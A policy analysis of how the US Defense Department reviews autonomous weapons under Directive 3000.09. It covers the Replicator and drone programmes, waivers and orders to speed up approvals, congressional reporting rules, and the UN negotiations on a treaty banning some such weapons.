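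In the most direct account, T.S. Allen said that when he left the team, it had delivered hundreds of drones to troops and put thousands more on contract, which factories were still producing. The Congressional Research Service attributes its figure of "only hundreds" to one former defence official and links to the Brookings event, so its source is almost certainly Allen. Responsible Statecraft then cites the research service. These sources may therefore all rely on one remark by Allen, which described the situation roughly two months before the deadline.

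Officials may have called this "on track" because they were counting orders, but Hicks had promised to field the systems, and drones still on the assembly line don't count as fielded. On the evidence available, Replicator missed its target.

The main press account of Replicator's problems is a Wall Street Journal report of 26 September 2025, which relied on people familiar with the programme. According to DroneXL (2025), the report described several systems that failed repeatedly in testing. UNN's *US military faces difficulties deploying AI-based weapons* says the report also found that the military was struggling to work out how to use some systems in the field. An opinion article in Defense One, *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare*, blames drones that were too expensive and slow to make, candidate systems that existed only as concepts, and the lack of a permanent budget.

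The former officials disagreed with the critics mainly about how much the faults mattered. Kumar accepted that some of the gambles had not succeeded in two years and that the software had been the real challenge. T.S. Allen recalled an Army brigade commander who had no modern drones before Replicator and came to consider the new ones among his most lethal weapons. The commander's staff then spent about an hour listing things that the team still had to fix. Allen thought the Army probably needed ten times as many systems as Replicator had delivered.

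Supporters also argue that the initiative changed how the Pentagon buys. The author's biography in a paper by Hicks and Sherman (2026) lists it among the innovations that sped up fielding. Changing how the Pentagon buys was part of the aim from the start, as the name suggests, but such a change is much harder to check than a count of drones. Bill Greenwalt, a military analyst, told Congress in October 2023 that the acquisition system was "simply not capable" of meeting such a timetable except in very limited circumstances, and the result is closer to his forecast than to Hicks's.

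If the reports of failed tests are right, they are partly reassuring. The failures delayed the drones, but they happened in trials rather than in combat.

In September 2024 the Pentagon announced a second phase, Replicator 2, to defend against small drones. In August 2025 Hegseth moved its resources into a new organisation, Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which announced its first purchase on 11 January 2026. Because defensive systems often attack only other drones, many could qualify for the directive's exemptions. A 2026 memo has also sped up approvals for these systems.

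### The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group

The rest of Replicator went to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG). In December 2025 Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of Indo-Pacific Command, said Replicator was alive under a new name, according to Breaking Defense's *‘It’s alive’*. He described live exercises and simulations that used the drones to deny an enemy control of the air or sea. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said the group was working on larger one-way attack drones, which destroy themselves when they strike. A separate programme, Drone Dominance, was buying small ones.

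DAWG received $225.9 million for fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027, the administration requested $54.6 billion, roughly 240 times as much.

| Fiscal year | For | Amount | Status of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Replicator | $300 million | Request to move money from other programmes |
| 2024 | Replicator | $200 million | Appropriated |
| 2025 | Replicator | $500 million | Requested |
| 2026 | DAWG | $225.9 million | Received |
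| 2027 | DAWG | $54.6 billion | Requested |

The comparison exaggerates the growth. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request brought together "all unmanned efforts", including training, maintenance and operations, under one department-wide heading for the first time. Some of the money would therefore replace spending that used to appear elsewhere. The official gave a total of $53.6 billion. The $1 billion difference may be the part in the regular defence budget, which Defense One reports was only $1 billion.

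The administration wanted the rest through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget bills by a simple majority. DAWG would have up to five years to spend it. Defense One called the political path uncertain and doubted that such a small office had enough contracting officers, lawyers and programme managers to handle the money. It also reported that some lawmakers feared the directive was inadequate for autonomous weapons on this scale.

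Senators had already raised the question of human oversight in March 2026, days after US forces first used one-way attack drones in combat, against Iran. The drone was LUCAS, a copy of the Iranian Shahed-136. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base* (2026), Senator Mark Kelly said LUCAS had autonomous protection against jamming and, he believed, some ability to swarm. He asked what human oversight there was when a drone selected a target. Major General Steven Marks, DAWG's director, offered a classified briefing on LUCAS. When Kelly asked about drones in general, Marks replied that every system must comply with the law of armed conflict. He did not mention the senior review or address Kelly's point that the directive lets a weapon engage without a person involved at that moment.

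At the same hearing Travis Metz, who managed Drone Dominance, said that operators were "on the loop" with its drones 100% of the time. In the directive's terms, that would make the drones operator-supervised autonomous weapons, and attack drones of that kind need senior review. He may have meant only that operators stayed in control. Companies in the first competition had used several methods, including automated target recognition for the last 100 metres. A drone is semi-autonomous if the pilot chooses a vehicle and the software only keeps the drone on course for it, but not if the pilot sends the drone towards a tree line and the software finds a vehicle there.

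After that competition, the programme was ordering 30,000 small attack drones at about $5,000 each, and it planned to buy another 50,000 or 60,000 in the second round, starting in August. Metz said the second round would reward drones that pilots did not have to fly continuously. Owen West, the Pentagon's senior adviser for the programme, wanted to add more autonomy by the second or third round. Greater autonomy in flight doesn't trigger the review, but under heavy jamming a drone that can fly without a pilot is most useful if it can also finish the attack without one.

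### Project Agincourt and the new command

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command that would have "service-like authorities", meaning powers similar to those of the Army or Navy. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that Hegseth wanted to combine buying with operations so that troops, engineers and companies could change a system quickly as they learned from it. The target date for the command is 1 October 2027.

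West, who had become director of the Defense Innovation Unit, took leave to run Project Agincourt with Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL. The project is preparing the command. Their memo of 30 November set the first deadlines, according to Vincent. They wanted guidance sent to the forces by 4 December, talks with Congress about the command's powers by 31 December, and a nominee for commander to reach President Trump by 7 January 2027. A new combatant command needs legislation. If Congress does not pass it, the defense secretary can delegate powers he already has, according to the memo.

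In early December 2026, the command had an approved mission and a timetable but no permanent commander and no statute. The reported mission does not change the directive, so the same officials would have to review any autonomous weapon the command sponsored.

The command's way of buying fits the directive less easily. In their October letter, West and Strasiser wrote that the goal was "not a particular drone" but "a system built to adapt at scale", according to MeriTalk. They also wanted regional commanders to choose their own mix of systems, because the Pacific and Europe need different ones. A drone approved to attack ships in the open Pacific could fall outside that approval if a commander in Europe used it near a busy port, because the environment would be different.

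### One review for each weapon, thousands of weapons

Buying more of the same weapon adds little review work, because officials approve types of weapons rather than individual units. They could review a drone once and let the Army buy 50,000. Review becomes difficult when there are many types and they change often.

If ten companies won orders in each of Drone Dominance's six-month rounds, and every drone could select targets, the two approvals needed for each type would add up to 40 decisions a year. According to the Pentagon, no weapon had needed this review process by 2019. The real number would be lower because some drones would return in later rounds and some would be semi-autonomous, but other programmes could add more.

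Metz told the senators that companies might retrain the models in their drones every night or every week. If ten companies each retrained one model weekly, the department would have 520 new versions a year. Most of the changes would probably be too minor to need a new review, but for nightly updates, someone in the programme office or the company would almost certainly make that decision. That strengthens the case for Gregory Allen's suggestion that officials specify in advance which changes need another review.

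Officials could also save time by reviewing the shared software once instead of for every drone that uses it. Defense One reports that DAWG wants software it can load on to any cheap drone. But the same software may recognise a lorry through one camera and miss it through a poorer one, so officials would need to test each combination of sensor and airframe, or at least the worst sensor and the least stable airframe.

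A larger purchase also makes each approval more consequential. Running 300 trials without an error can't rule out a 1% error rate. At that rate, if troops used all 30,000 drones from the first order and the drones selected their own targets, they would make about 300 mistaken attacks. Officials would therefore have good reason to ask for more trials when a service plans to buy more drones. They could also approve a small batch for fielding and wait for results before allowing the rest.

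Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a human in the loop. Defense One argues that keeping one becomes a "mathematical impossibility" with thousands of drones, but the arithmetic is less prohibitive than that. If a person needs 20 seconds to choose each target, one operator would need more than five and a half hours to choose targets for 1,000 drones, but 100 operators could do it in under four minutes. The larger obstacles are finding enough trained operators and keeping the links open when the enemy jams them. A service that can't solve those problems will want drones that choose their own targets, which are the weapons that go to senior review.

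At the Brookings event, someone asked how much faster the Pentagon could go if Congress wanted 50 Replicators at once. T.S. Allen thought the main constraints would be skilled programme managers and leaders' attention, because a deputy secretary doesn't have time to direct 50 programmes personally. The senior review depends on officials of similar rank, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, so their time may also limit how many autonomous weapons it can consider.

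## How the review can be waived, sped up or rewritten

The Pentagon can loosen the senior review without abolishing it. The deputy secretary can waive it for a particular weapon, the department's leaders can push officials to decide faster, and the secretary or deputy secretary can rewrite the directive. President Trump ordered a rewrite in June 2026, but the Pentagon had not announced or published one by 4 December, three months after his deadline.

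### Waiving the review

Under the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the three under secretaries who take part in the review can each request a waiver. The Army and Navy can't request one directly, so they have to persuade one of these four officials. Since one request is enough, an official who favoured a weapon could request a waiver to get around a colleague who was about to refuse approval. The text doesn't bar the deputy secretary from granting a waiver after a refusal.

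The directive doesn't define urgent military need. Troops who are losing ground because jamming has cut the links to their drones would have a strong case for a waiver. Officials could also argue that matching China's numbers, Hicks's reason for Replicator, is urgent, although that need will probably last for years. The directive sets no limit on how long a waiver lasts or how many weapons it covers.

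A waiver can lift every requirement in the directive's section on the senior review, as well as the paragraph that requires the approvals. The other sections still apply.

| Requirement | After a full waiver |
|---|---|
| Approval by three officials before development and again before fielding | Removed |
| New approval for a substantially modified weapon | Removed |
| Senior officials' check that the design accounts for risks to non-targets | Removed |
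| Design that allows appropriate levels of human judgment | Still applies |
| Realistic testing, including tests of later software changes | Still applies |
| Legal review by the service or agency | Still applies |
| Training for operators and commanders | Still applies |
| Duty to follow the law of war and the rules of engagement | Still applies |

The risk to non-targets is a partial exception to this division, because the directive lists it as a separate criterion only in the section that a waiver removes. Under a waiver, designers would still have to minimise unintended engagements, but they would no longer have to show senior officials how the design and planned use protect people and objects that are not targets.

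Suppose the Army wants to use the strike drone from the earlier example in a war that has already begun, and the deputy secretary waives both approvals. The Army still has to test the drone, train its soldiers and have lawyers review the weapon. But nobody outside the Army has to confirm that the tests were good enough, unless the director of operational testing oversees the programme. In a senior review, an under secretary might notice that the trials had included no tractors and refuse to sign. With a waiver, the Army could decide for itself that the results gave "sufficient confidence".

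A waiver may also save less time than it seems to, because it doesn't shorten the trials against decoys and jamming, which probably take much longer than collecting three signatures. A service in a hurry would be tempted to cut those trials, and the officials most likely to object would no longer be part of the decision.

The Pentagon is unlikely to announce a waiver publicly, because it has declined to discuss individual weapons under review, but it must now notify the congressional defence committees.

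### Orders to move faster

In January 2026 a Pentagon memo declared that the department would become an "AI-first" fighting force in all its components. The NPR report that KJZZ carried describes no change to the senior review. Hegseth could have changed the review by memo, but there is no public sign that he did. Under a general order to hurry, the same officials must still sign, but the order could influence their decisions about how much confidence is sufficient and what level of failure is acceptable.

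On 28 September 2026, Hegseth signed a memo with more specific instructions for counter-drone systems, which include jammers, nets and interceptor drones. According to ExecutiveGov, a news site about government contracting, an official who rejects a request for a counter-drone system must now sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the organisation that took over Replicator's counter-drone work. If an official hasn't answered within 30 days, the requester must notify the secretary's front office. Officials are to give interim or conditional approval when tests point to low or manageable risk, so that troops can use a system while others finish the paperwork.

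These instructions differ sharply from the rules for the senior review.

| Situation | Counter-drone memo | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Officials don't respond | The secretary's office hears after 30 days | No deadline |
| Officials refuse | They must sign an explanation | No duty to explain |
| The paperwork is incomplete | Interim approval is possible if the tested risk is low or manageable | No provision for interim approval |
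| Another office has already cleared the system | Officials must use the existing documents | An earlier senior approval counts unless the weapon differs substantially |
| Lawyers review the weapon | Generally within 10 days of receiving the information they need | No time limit |

No published account of the memo connects it with Directive 3000.09. According to the department's official announcement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the memo did not change existing policies on the operational use of these systems.

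Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that the services now send completed legal reviews to the general counsel's office through the task force's legal adviser. The corrected copy also omits a line about a "fielding review" that a deputy general counsel would have helped to coordinate. The phrase resembles the directive's approval before fielding, but Vincent treats the change as a matter of which lawyers do the work.

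Many counter-drone weapons are already exempt from senior review. Nothing suggests that the memo exempts the others, such as an interceptor that chooses which drones to ram without human supervision.

The memo matters more for the exempt weapons because the legal review is one of the few checks they still face. Ten days may be enough for a drone that fires a net, but not for an interceptor with new target-recognition software that a unit plans to fly over a city. The ten days begin only when the lawyers have the information they need, which gives them some protection because they can ask for missing test data first.

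Hegseth wrote that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection against drones. His case is reasonable, since unauthorised drones have been flying over US military bases in growing numbers and a commander without a working defence is also taking a risk. But the memo gives officials a reason to approve, because those who refuse must sign an explanation, while the published summaries mention no equivalent duty for those who approve. If an interceptor later hits a civilian aircraft, investigators might find little record of why its use was approved.

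### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which covers AI across the military and intelligence agencies. It gives the secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an updated directive, and requires a review every year after that.

As of 4 December 2026, there was no public sign of an update to the 2023 directive. The Pentagon could have issued a new version without announcing it, but it announced the 2023 revision in a press release, *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*.

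The Pentagon allows 160 working days for checking and approving a new directive. If a revision took that long, even a draft finished on the day Trump signed the memorandum would not be approved until late January 2027. The secretary can presumably speed this up, but 90 days was a tight deadline, so the delay doesn't show that officials are resisting the order.

Trump's memorandum doesn't specify what should change, and it mentions neither the senior review nor the standard of human judgment. The update must be consistent with four aims for military AI, which the White House calls adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. These aims could favor conflicting changes to the text.

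Agencies are to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" as part of adoption. An official could call the senior review such a barrier, especially the first approval, which comes before anyone has built a finished weapon. The Pentagon could drop that approval and still say that senior officials review every non-exempt weapon before troops use it.

Under assurance, the memorandum requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and to correct it when needed. On a strict reading, a drone that searches for targets without a radio link can't meet that definition, because nobody can monitor or correct it in flight. The 2023 directive allows such a drone if officials approve it, so a revision that applied the definition strictly would be tighter than the current rule. The Pentagon could avoid this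 result by counting developers' monitoring between flights, or by arguing that a 20-minute flight needs no correction.

The law firm Crowell & Moring warned its clients in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) that the update could radically change the American approach to warfare with AI. That is possible, but the order doesn't require it.

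A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth to warn against a rushed revision. He thought weaker safeguards could lead autonomous weapons to hit American or allied troops, or civilians in countries that host US forces. A host government might then close its bases or airspace to the United States. That would give an enemy a reason to cause such an accident by tricking a weapon that the Pentagon had fielded too quickly. Gallego asked Hegseth whether the department had studied this risk, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff working on civilian harm.

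Gallego's argument is useful because it doesn't depend on moral objections to autonomous weapons. An official who cares only about military strength still has a reason to want thorough testing, since one bad strike near an allied town could harm the United States more than a few months' delay would. The argument is weaker for weapons used far from allies or civilians, such as drones that attack warships in the open ocean.

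A revision could also widen the rule. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, written after Trump's order, proposes that the Pentagon treat the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system itself. A targeting program with no connection to a weapon, which the 2023 directive arguably doesn't cover, would then have to meet the directive's standards for human judgment and testing. Software that could also launch an attack without a person would probably need senior review.

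### Small changes that could matter

A new revision could go further than the 2023 one in loosening the review without changing its basic structure. The Pentagon could move approval from the under secretaries to the service secretaries, which would give the decision to the people who want to buy the weapons. It could exempt attritable drones below a certain warhead size, or drop the rule that a semi-autonomous weapon must have no intended autonomous mode. That last change would exempt a loitering munition with a switchable target-recognition mode as long as its sponsor promised not to use the mode. In each case, officials could still truthfully say that the directive requires senior review for some autonomous weapons.

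Yearly reviews would make such changes easier by giving officials a regular occasion to propose them. If officials changed the text often, a company could get approval for development under one version and face different criteria when it applied to field the weapon. But frequent revision could also fix known problems sooner, such as the lack of a rule on retraining.

### What the Pentagon must tell Congress

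Congress has responded to the directive in each of the last three annual defence authorisation acts, which set policy for the Pentagon, by requiring the department to report what it has done. The Congressional Research Service summarises the provisions, and *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, reproduces the text of the newest.

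| Act | What the Pentagon must send the defence committees | When |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024, section 251 | A description of any change to the directive, with the reasons | Within 30 days |
| Fiscal 2025, section 1066 | A report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons | Every year until the end of 2029 |
| Fiscal 2026, section 1061 | Notice of any waiver, with the reasons, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration | Within 30 days after the waiver |

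The directive doesn't require the deputy secretary to justify a waiver, but the 2026 act requires the secretary to notify Congress and justify it. This requirement also covers any successor directive. The notice must be unclassified, though the secretary can add a classified annex. The secretary has to send the notice to the congressional committees, but the act doesn't require making it public. The act also adds information about legal reviews to the yearly report.

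These notices could discourage weak waivers, because an official who has to explain a waiver within a month may hesitate to call an ordinary delay an urgent military need. Members of Congress can respond to a notice by questioning the people involved, holding hearings, or refusing to fund the weapon in the next budget. They can also pass a law, although the president can veto it.

The committees can't stop a waiver before it takes effect. Suppose the deputy secretary waives the review for 2,000 strike drones on 1 March and the Army launches the first ones four days later. The notice is due by 31 March, when the Army may already have used them all. Members could try to block the next order or ask what the drones hit. Preventing the attacks would take a different law, such as one that delayed any waiver until the committees had received notice, with an exception for troops in immediate danger.

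Some ways of avoiding the review trigger no notice. If a programme office decides, even wrongly, that its drone is semi-autonomous, no notice is required because nobody has issued a waiver or changed the directive. The drone might also be missing from the yearly report on lethal autonomous weapons, because the office didn't count it as one. The under secretary for policy can also issue guidance on how to apply the directive, which could, for instance, interpret "specific target group" more loosely without changing the text.

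Hegseth could also send the Army a memo ordering it to field a particular weapon without review. His lawyers might argue that the order was neither a waiver under the directive nor a change to it. The weapon should still appear in the yearly report if it was lethal and autonomous, but the report could come many months later.

Members of Congress can look for information elsewhere, such as from the companies that make the drones, but that may now be harder. On 20 November 2026 Trump ordered federal contractors to tell the White House immediately about congressional requests concerning their work with the executive branch, according to Crowell & Moring. Contractors must withhold communications that officials consider covered by executive privilege. The Pentagon's required notices to Congress therefore matter more, because committees may have fewer ways to check what the Pentagon tells them.

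### Writing the review into law

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft for fiscal 2027 would do more than require notices. The committee finished the draft on 10 June 2026, five days after Trump ordered the revision. According to the Arms Control Association, much of the draft's language comes from a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the Republican majority accepted.

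If Congress wrote the review process into law, the Pentagon could no longer abolish it by issuing a new directive. Depending on the wording, the law might also prevent the secretary from delegating the approvals to lower-ranking officials. If Congress included the waiver in the law, the deputy secretary could still set the review aside for an urgent need, although Congress could define "urgent" more narrowly than the directive does.

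The draft would also make the standard of human judgment somewhat more specific. Covered systems would have to let operators supervise them and intervene or stop them, and would need a fail-safe that lets people take manual control. They would have to send operators enough data for monitoring and record how they selected targets. The Pentagon would keep a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

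Read literally, some of these requirements would be stricter than the directive. The strike drone in the earlier example would seem to fail them because its operators cannot intervene, and so would the radar-hunting Harpy in its autonomous mode. Yet the Arms Control Association describes the committee as largely endorsing lethal autonomous weapons, and the draft calls for the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The senators may have meant that operators should be able to intervene whenever they have a link to the weapon. If so, the final text needs to make that clear, because the weapons the Pentagon most wants include some that work without a link.

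The records would help answer questions that the public evidence leaves open. A list of near misses could show whether a type of drone keeps mistaking lorries for guns, even if it hasn't yet caused a disaster. But the draft would give the testing office more work, and the Arms Control Association says the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

Other bills were narrower or went further in particular areas. The committee's draft would bar autonomous systems and AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Senator Kristen Gillibrand's bill of 2 June would also ban the use of AI to choose nuclear targets, a ban the committee left out. Senators Mark Kelly and Elissa Slotkin also had bills, and the committee adopted substantial parts of Kelly's.

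Williams (2026) reported in July, in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, that the House had passed its version of the annual defence bill by 216 votes to 212. The two chambers must agree on one text before it can become law. In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) interpreted many provisions in both versions as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy. This reading suggests some support for limits in each chamber, but it doesn't show that the House would accept the Senate committee's rules on autonomous weapons.

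The bill had not passed by mid-November 2026. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reported that Senator Tim Kaine, a member of the committee, expected Congress to settle it alongside the defence spending bills. Legal 500 reported that the hardest problem was agreeing on total defence spending, and that Republicans wanted to advance their priorities before Democrats took control of both chambers in January 2027.

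If the bill isn't enacted before the new Congress begins, its supporters will have to introduce the provisions again. Democrats have promised close oversight of the Pentagon, and a Democratic majority might write stricter rules than the committee did. Trump could veto them, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

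## The proposed alternative of prohibiting some autonomous weapons

Even if Congress wrote the senior review into law, the Pentagon could seek approval for almost any autonomous weapon, including one that targets people. Many other governments want a treaty that would ban some of these weapons outright.

### What a treaty would forbid

In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed that states ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot predict well enough, as well as those that target people directly. States would restrict the rest, for instance by limiting the kinds of target, the length and area of a search, and use near civilians. In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) published a working paper on what a binding treaty should contain.

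A commander who can't foresee what a weapon will hit can't judge beforehand whether the attack is lawful. Weapons aimed at people pose a difficulty because soldiers stop being lawful targets when they surrender or are badly wounded, which can happen in a moment. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser with the Red Cross, doubts that machines can read signs of surrender or injury in context as a person can, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026).

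Human Rights Watch and Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic propose similar rules, but based on whether people control a weapon rather than whether they can predict it. They would ban weapons that by their nature select and engage targets "without meaningful human control", ban those that target people, and require meaningful control over all others. The strike drone in the earlier example fails a strict test of control but might still be predictable enough for the ICRC.

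The table compares the treatment of several weapons, most of them from earlier examples, under the directive and under the ICRC's proposal.

| Weapon and use | Directive 3000.09 | Two-part proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Javelin fired at a tank the gunner chose | Exempt from senior review | Unaffected, because it isn't autonomous |
| Supervised Phalanx defending a crewed ship against missiles | Exempt from senior review | Allowed, with limits |
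| Harpy searching for enemy radars | Senior review | Probably allowed, with limits on time and area |
| Drone searching a square for self-propelled guns | Senior review | Unclear, because the guns have crews |
| Sentry gun that picks out people to shoot | Senior review | Banned |
| Drone that keeps learning in combat, so that nobody can predict its targets | Senior review | Banned |

The ban on unpredictable weapons might change less than it seems. The directive already requires realistic tests, which a drone that rewrote its own targeting in combat could hardly pass. Unless the treaty created inspectors, each state would also decide how much unpredictability is too much for its own weapons. In the United States, the officials who already review autonomous weapons might make that decision, applying a stricter standard than they do now.

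The ban on targeting people would change more. Under the directive, three officials can approve a sentry gun that chooses whom to shoot, which the treaty would prohibit. The ban is also easier to apply in clear cases, because lawyers can check whether a weapon's target profile describes a person or a vehicle.

Crewed vehicles are the harder cases. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people by design or in practice. A drone designed to hunt self-propelled guns also kills their crews. On a broad reading, Türk's wording would ban that drone and perhaps also an automatic air-defence system that fires at crewed aircraft. Negotiators would have to settle how broadly the ban applies before anyone could say how many existing weapons the treaty would affect.

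### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed a treaty mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with 128 member states. Its protocols ban or restrict weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a new protocol.

The members set up a group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons in 2016. According to Events in Focus (2026), they asked it in 2023 to draft "a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding whether that instrument would be binding. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's December 2025 draft, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. This is close to the Pentagon's definition, so disagreement over what counts as autonomous is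 no longer the main obstacle.

On 4 September 2026, Le Poidevin of Reuters reported that US and Russian opposition had put the experts' final text in doubt. The 128 states agreed on a text the next day, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The convention's review conference, which meets every five years and opened in Geneva on 16 November, was to decide what to do with it.

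Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The United States proposed five more years of expert work on a non-binding instrument. On 21 November, after an all-night session, the conference agreed on two more years of expert work.

The expert group must now develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", and Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that "develop" replaced it. The treaty's supporters got a deadline, but the group may still recommend a voluntary instrument. The United States did not get the five years it sought or a guarantee that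 the instrument would be voluntary.

Accounts differ on which countries obstructed an agreement. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian article based on The Guardian's reporting, says Russia led the opposition and stalled from the first day, while diplomats said the American delegates sought a text everyone could accept. It also lists France and Germany among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement, whereas WGCU had counted both among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules.

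Estimates of how many states support a treaty vary with the question. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the experts' text, 66 of them members of the convention. It says 130 states favour a binding instrument in general, while Reuters put the number at about 100. The 66 members are more than half the convention's membership, which would be enough under majority voting but not under a consensus rule.

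### The votes in New York

The UN General Assembly has adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. It decides by majority, but these resolutions are not binding.

| Assembly vote | For | Against | Abstained | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | For |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | For |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against |

These totals don't measure support for a ban, since the United States voted for the first two resolutions while opposing a treaty. The 2025 text asked the convention's members to finish their draft "with a view to future negotiation", which Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) called a modest approach. Because the request was so mild, the change of administration probably explains the change in the American vote better than the wording does.

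In October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved a fourth resolution with 163 votes in favour. The ICRC cited the figure after the Geneva conference and described the resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument, but did not give the American vote. Support in the committee was higher than in 2024, when it was 161, and 2025, when it was 156. The full Assembly's 2025 vote was slightly higher than 163, but committee votes usually run lower because some delegations miss them.

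### The case against the directive

Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic assessed the 2023 directive against the treaty they want. They mainly object that it forbids nothing. Even a weapon that targets people can pass the senior review or receive a waiver. Under the directive's glossary, minimising failures doesn't mean "never engaging targets", but the critics think that for some weapons it should.

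They also object that the Pentagon removed the word "control" from several passages. The 2012 text, for instance, required designers to guard against failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". An official told campaigners that the department cut such references because people kept asking how control differed from judgment. This particular deletion seems to matter little in practice, since the 2023 glossary still lists enemy cyber attacks among the causes of failure that designers must minimise. But it is consistent with American diplomats' repeated objections to the word in international talks, where most other governments use it.

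Two further complaints concern the directive's reach. It allows the United States to sell autonomous weapons abroad under its ordinary export procedures, and the buyer doesn't have to run its own senior review. It also doesn't cover the CIA, the police or the border authorities. A treaty would bind the whole government, including the CIA, and every buyer that joined. But the convention deals with weapons in armed conflict, so a protocol under it might not cover a police force. Human Rights Watch therefore asks for a national law as well.

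The critics' case is strongest on weapons that target people, which the directive does not prohibit, although they want it to. They stop short of claiming that the directive does nothing to ensure human involvement, which would be a weaker argument. They concede that its requirements could help if officials applied them properly, and they ask the Pentagon to make its reviews public in the meantime.

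### Defensive weapons already in service

Defenders of review argue that a simple ban would prohibit weapons that almost nobody wants to abolish. Allen wrote in a CSIS article that dozens of militaries already use missile defences that select their own targets and that this use is broadly accepted. Horowitz, before he led the revision, called the directive's fundamental approach "sound" and "very responsible".

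Allen's point is a sound objection to requiring a person to approve every target, because a ship's crew under missile attack could not do so in time. But neither the ICRC nor Human Rights Watch proposes this requirement. States would keep the supervised Phalanx under restrictions, and Human Rights Watch is open to an exception for local defence.

The objection is stronger against some wordings of the ban. If "meaningful human control" required a live link to the weapon, the Harpy would be illegal, even though it attacks radars and has been in service for decades. If "targeting people in practice" covered aircraft crews, some uses of air defence would also be illegal. Negotiators could avoid both results by defining control and targets carefully, as the Pentagon did for its own exemptions.

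Allen also argues for keeping options open, because technology or a rival's behaviour might one day make new kinds of autonomous weapon desirable, and a review can respond case by case. According to Edwards, the US working paper of 4 November 2026 argues that nobody has shown autonomous weapons to be inherently indiscriminate, that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians, and that states can update non-binding rules faster than a treaty.

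The first two points are reasonable for weapons that attack vehicles or radars, since a missile that recognises its target may be safer than an unguided shell. They are harder to accept for weapons that choose people, because software would also have to recognise surrender and injury. If it could do that better than frightened soldiers, a ban would lead to more deaths. Many supporters would still want the ban. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, calls machines that target people by themselves "morally repugnant", an objection that better accuracy would not remove.

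The argument about speed is partly fair. The Guardian reports that the convention has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. But revising the directive also took more than a decade, and the United States asked for five more years just to develop a voluntary text.

### Whether rivals would comply

In 2023 the State Department argued that a treaty would hold back useful and even life-saving technology in the countries that obeyed it (Breaking Defense, 2023). A state could also cheat easily, because a drone that needs an operator's approval may look identical to one that doesn't, and the difference may be a software update that inspectors wouldn't see.

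Russia's conduct in Geneva supports the worry. China's position is less clear. The Guardian lists China among the states that expressed support for a new protocol or willingness to accept one, and the US delegation said that Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed human control of autonomous weapons that week. But China said in 2018 that it wanted to ban the use of such weapons and not their development, and in 2022 it proposed a definition that covered only weapons nobody could switch off. A treaty that banned only the use of weapons meeting that definition would restrict very little.

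Earlier bans suggest that a treaty can work even if some countries don't join. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons banned blinding lasers in 1995. When they couldn't agree to ban landmines, a group of states wrote the Ottawa Convention separately. The United States never joined it, but over time it stopped deploying landmines and reduced its stockpile, according to WGCU. States took the same route to ban cluster munitions in 2008.

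The landmine treaty also shows how such a ban can weaken. In 2025 Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states announced that they would leave it because they feared a Russian invasion. Countries with a dangerous neighbour might do the same with a ban on autonomous weapons. A ban may therefore fail when states most want the weapon, but the United States could also withdraw from it, so joining would be a less permanent commitment than Allen's argument about keeping options open would suggest.

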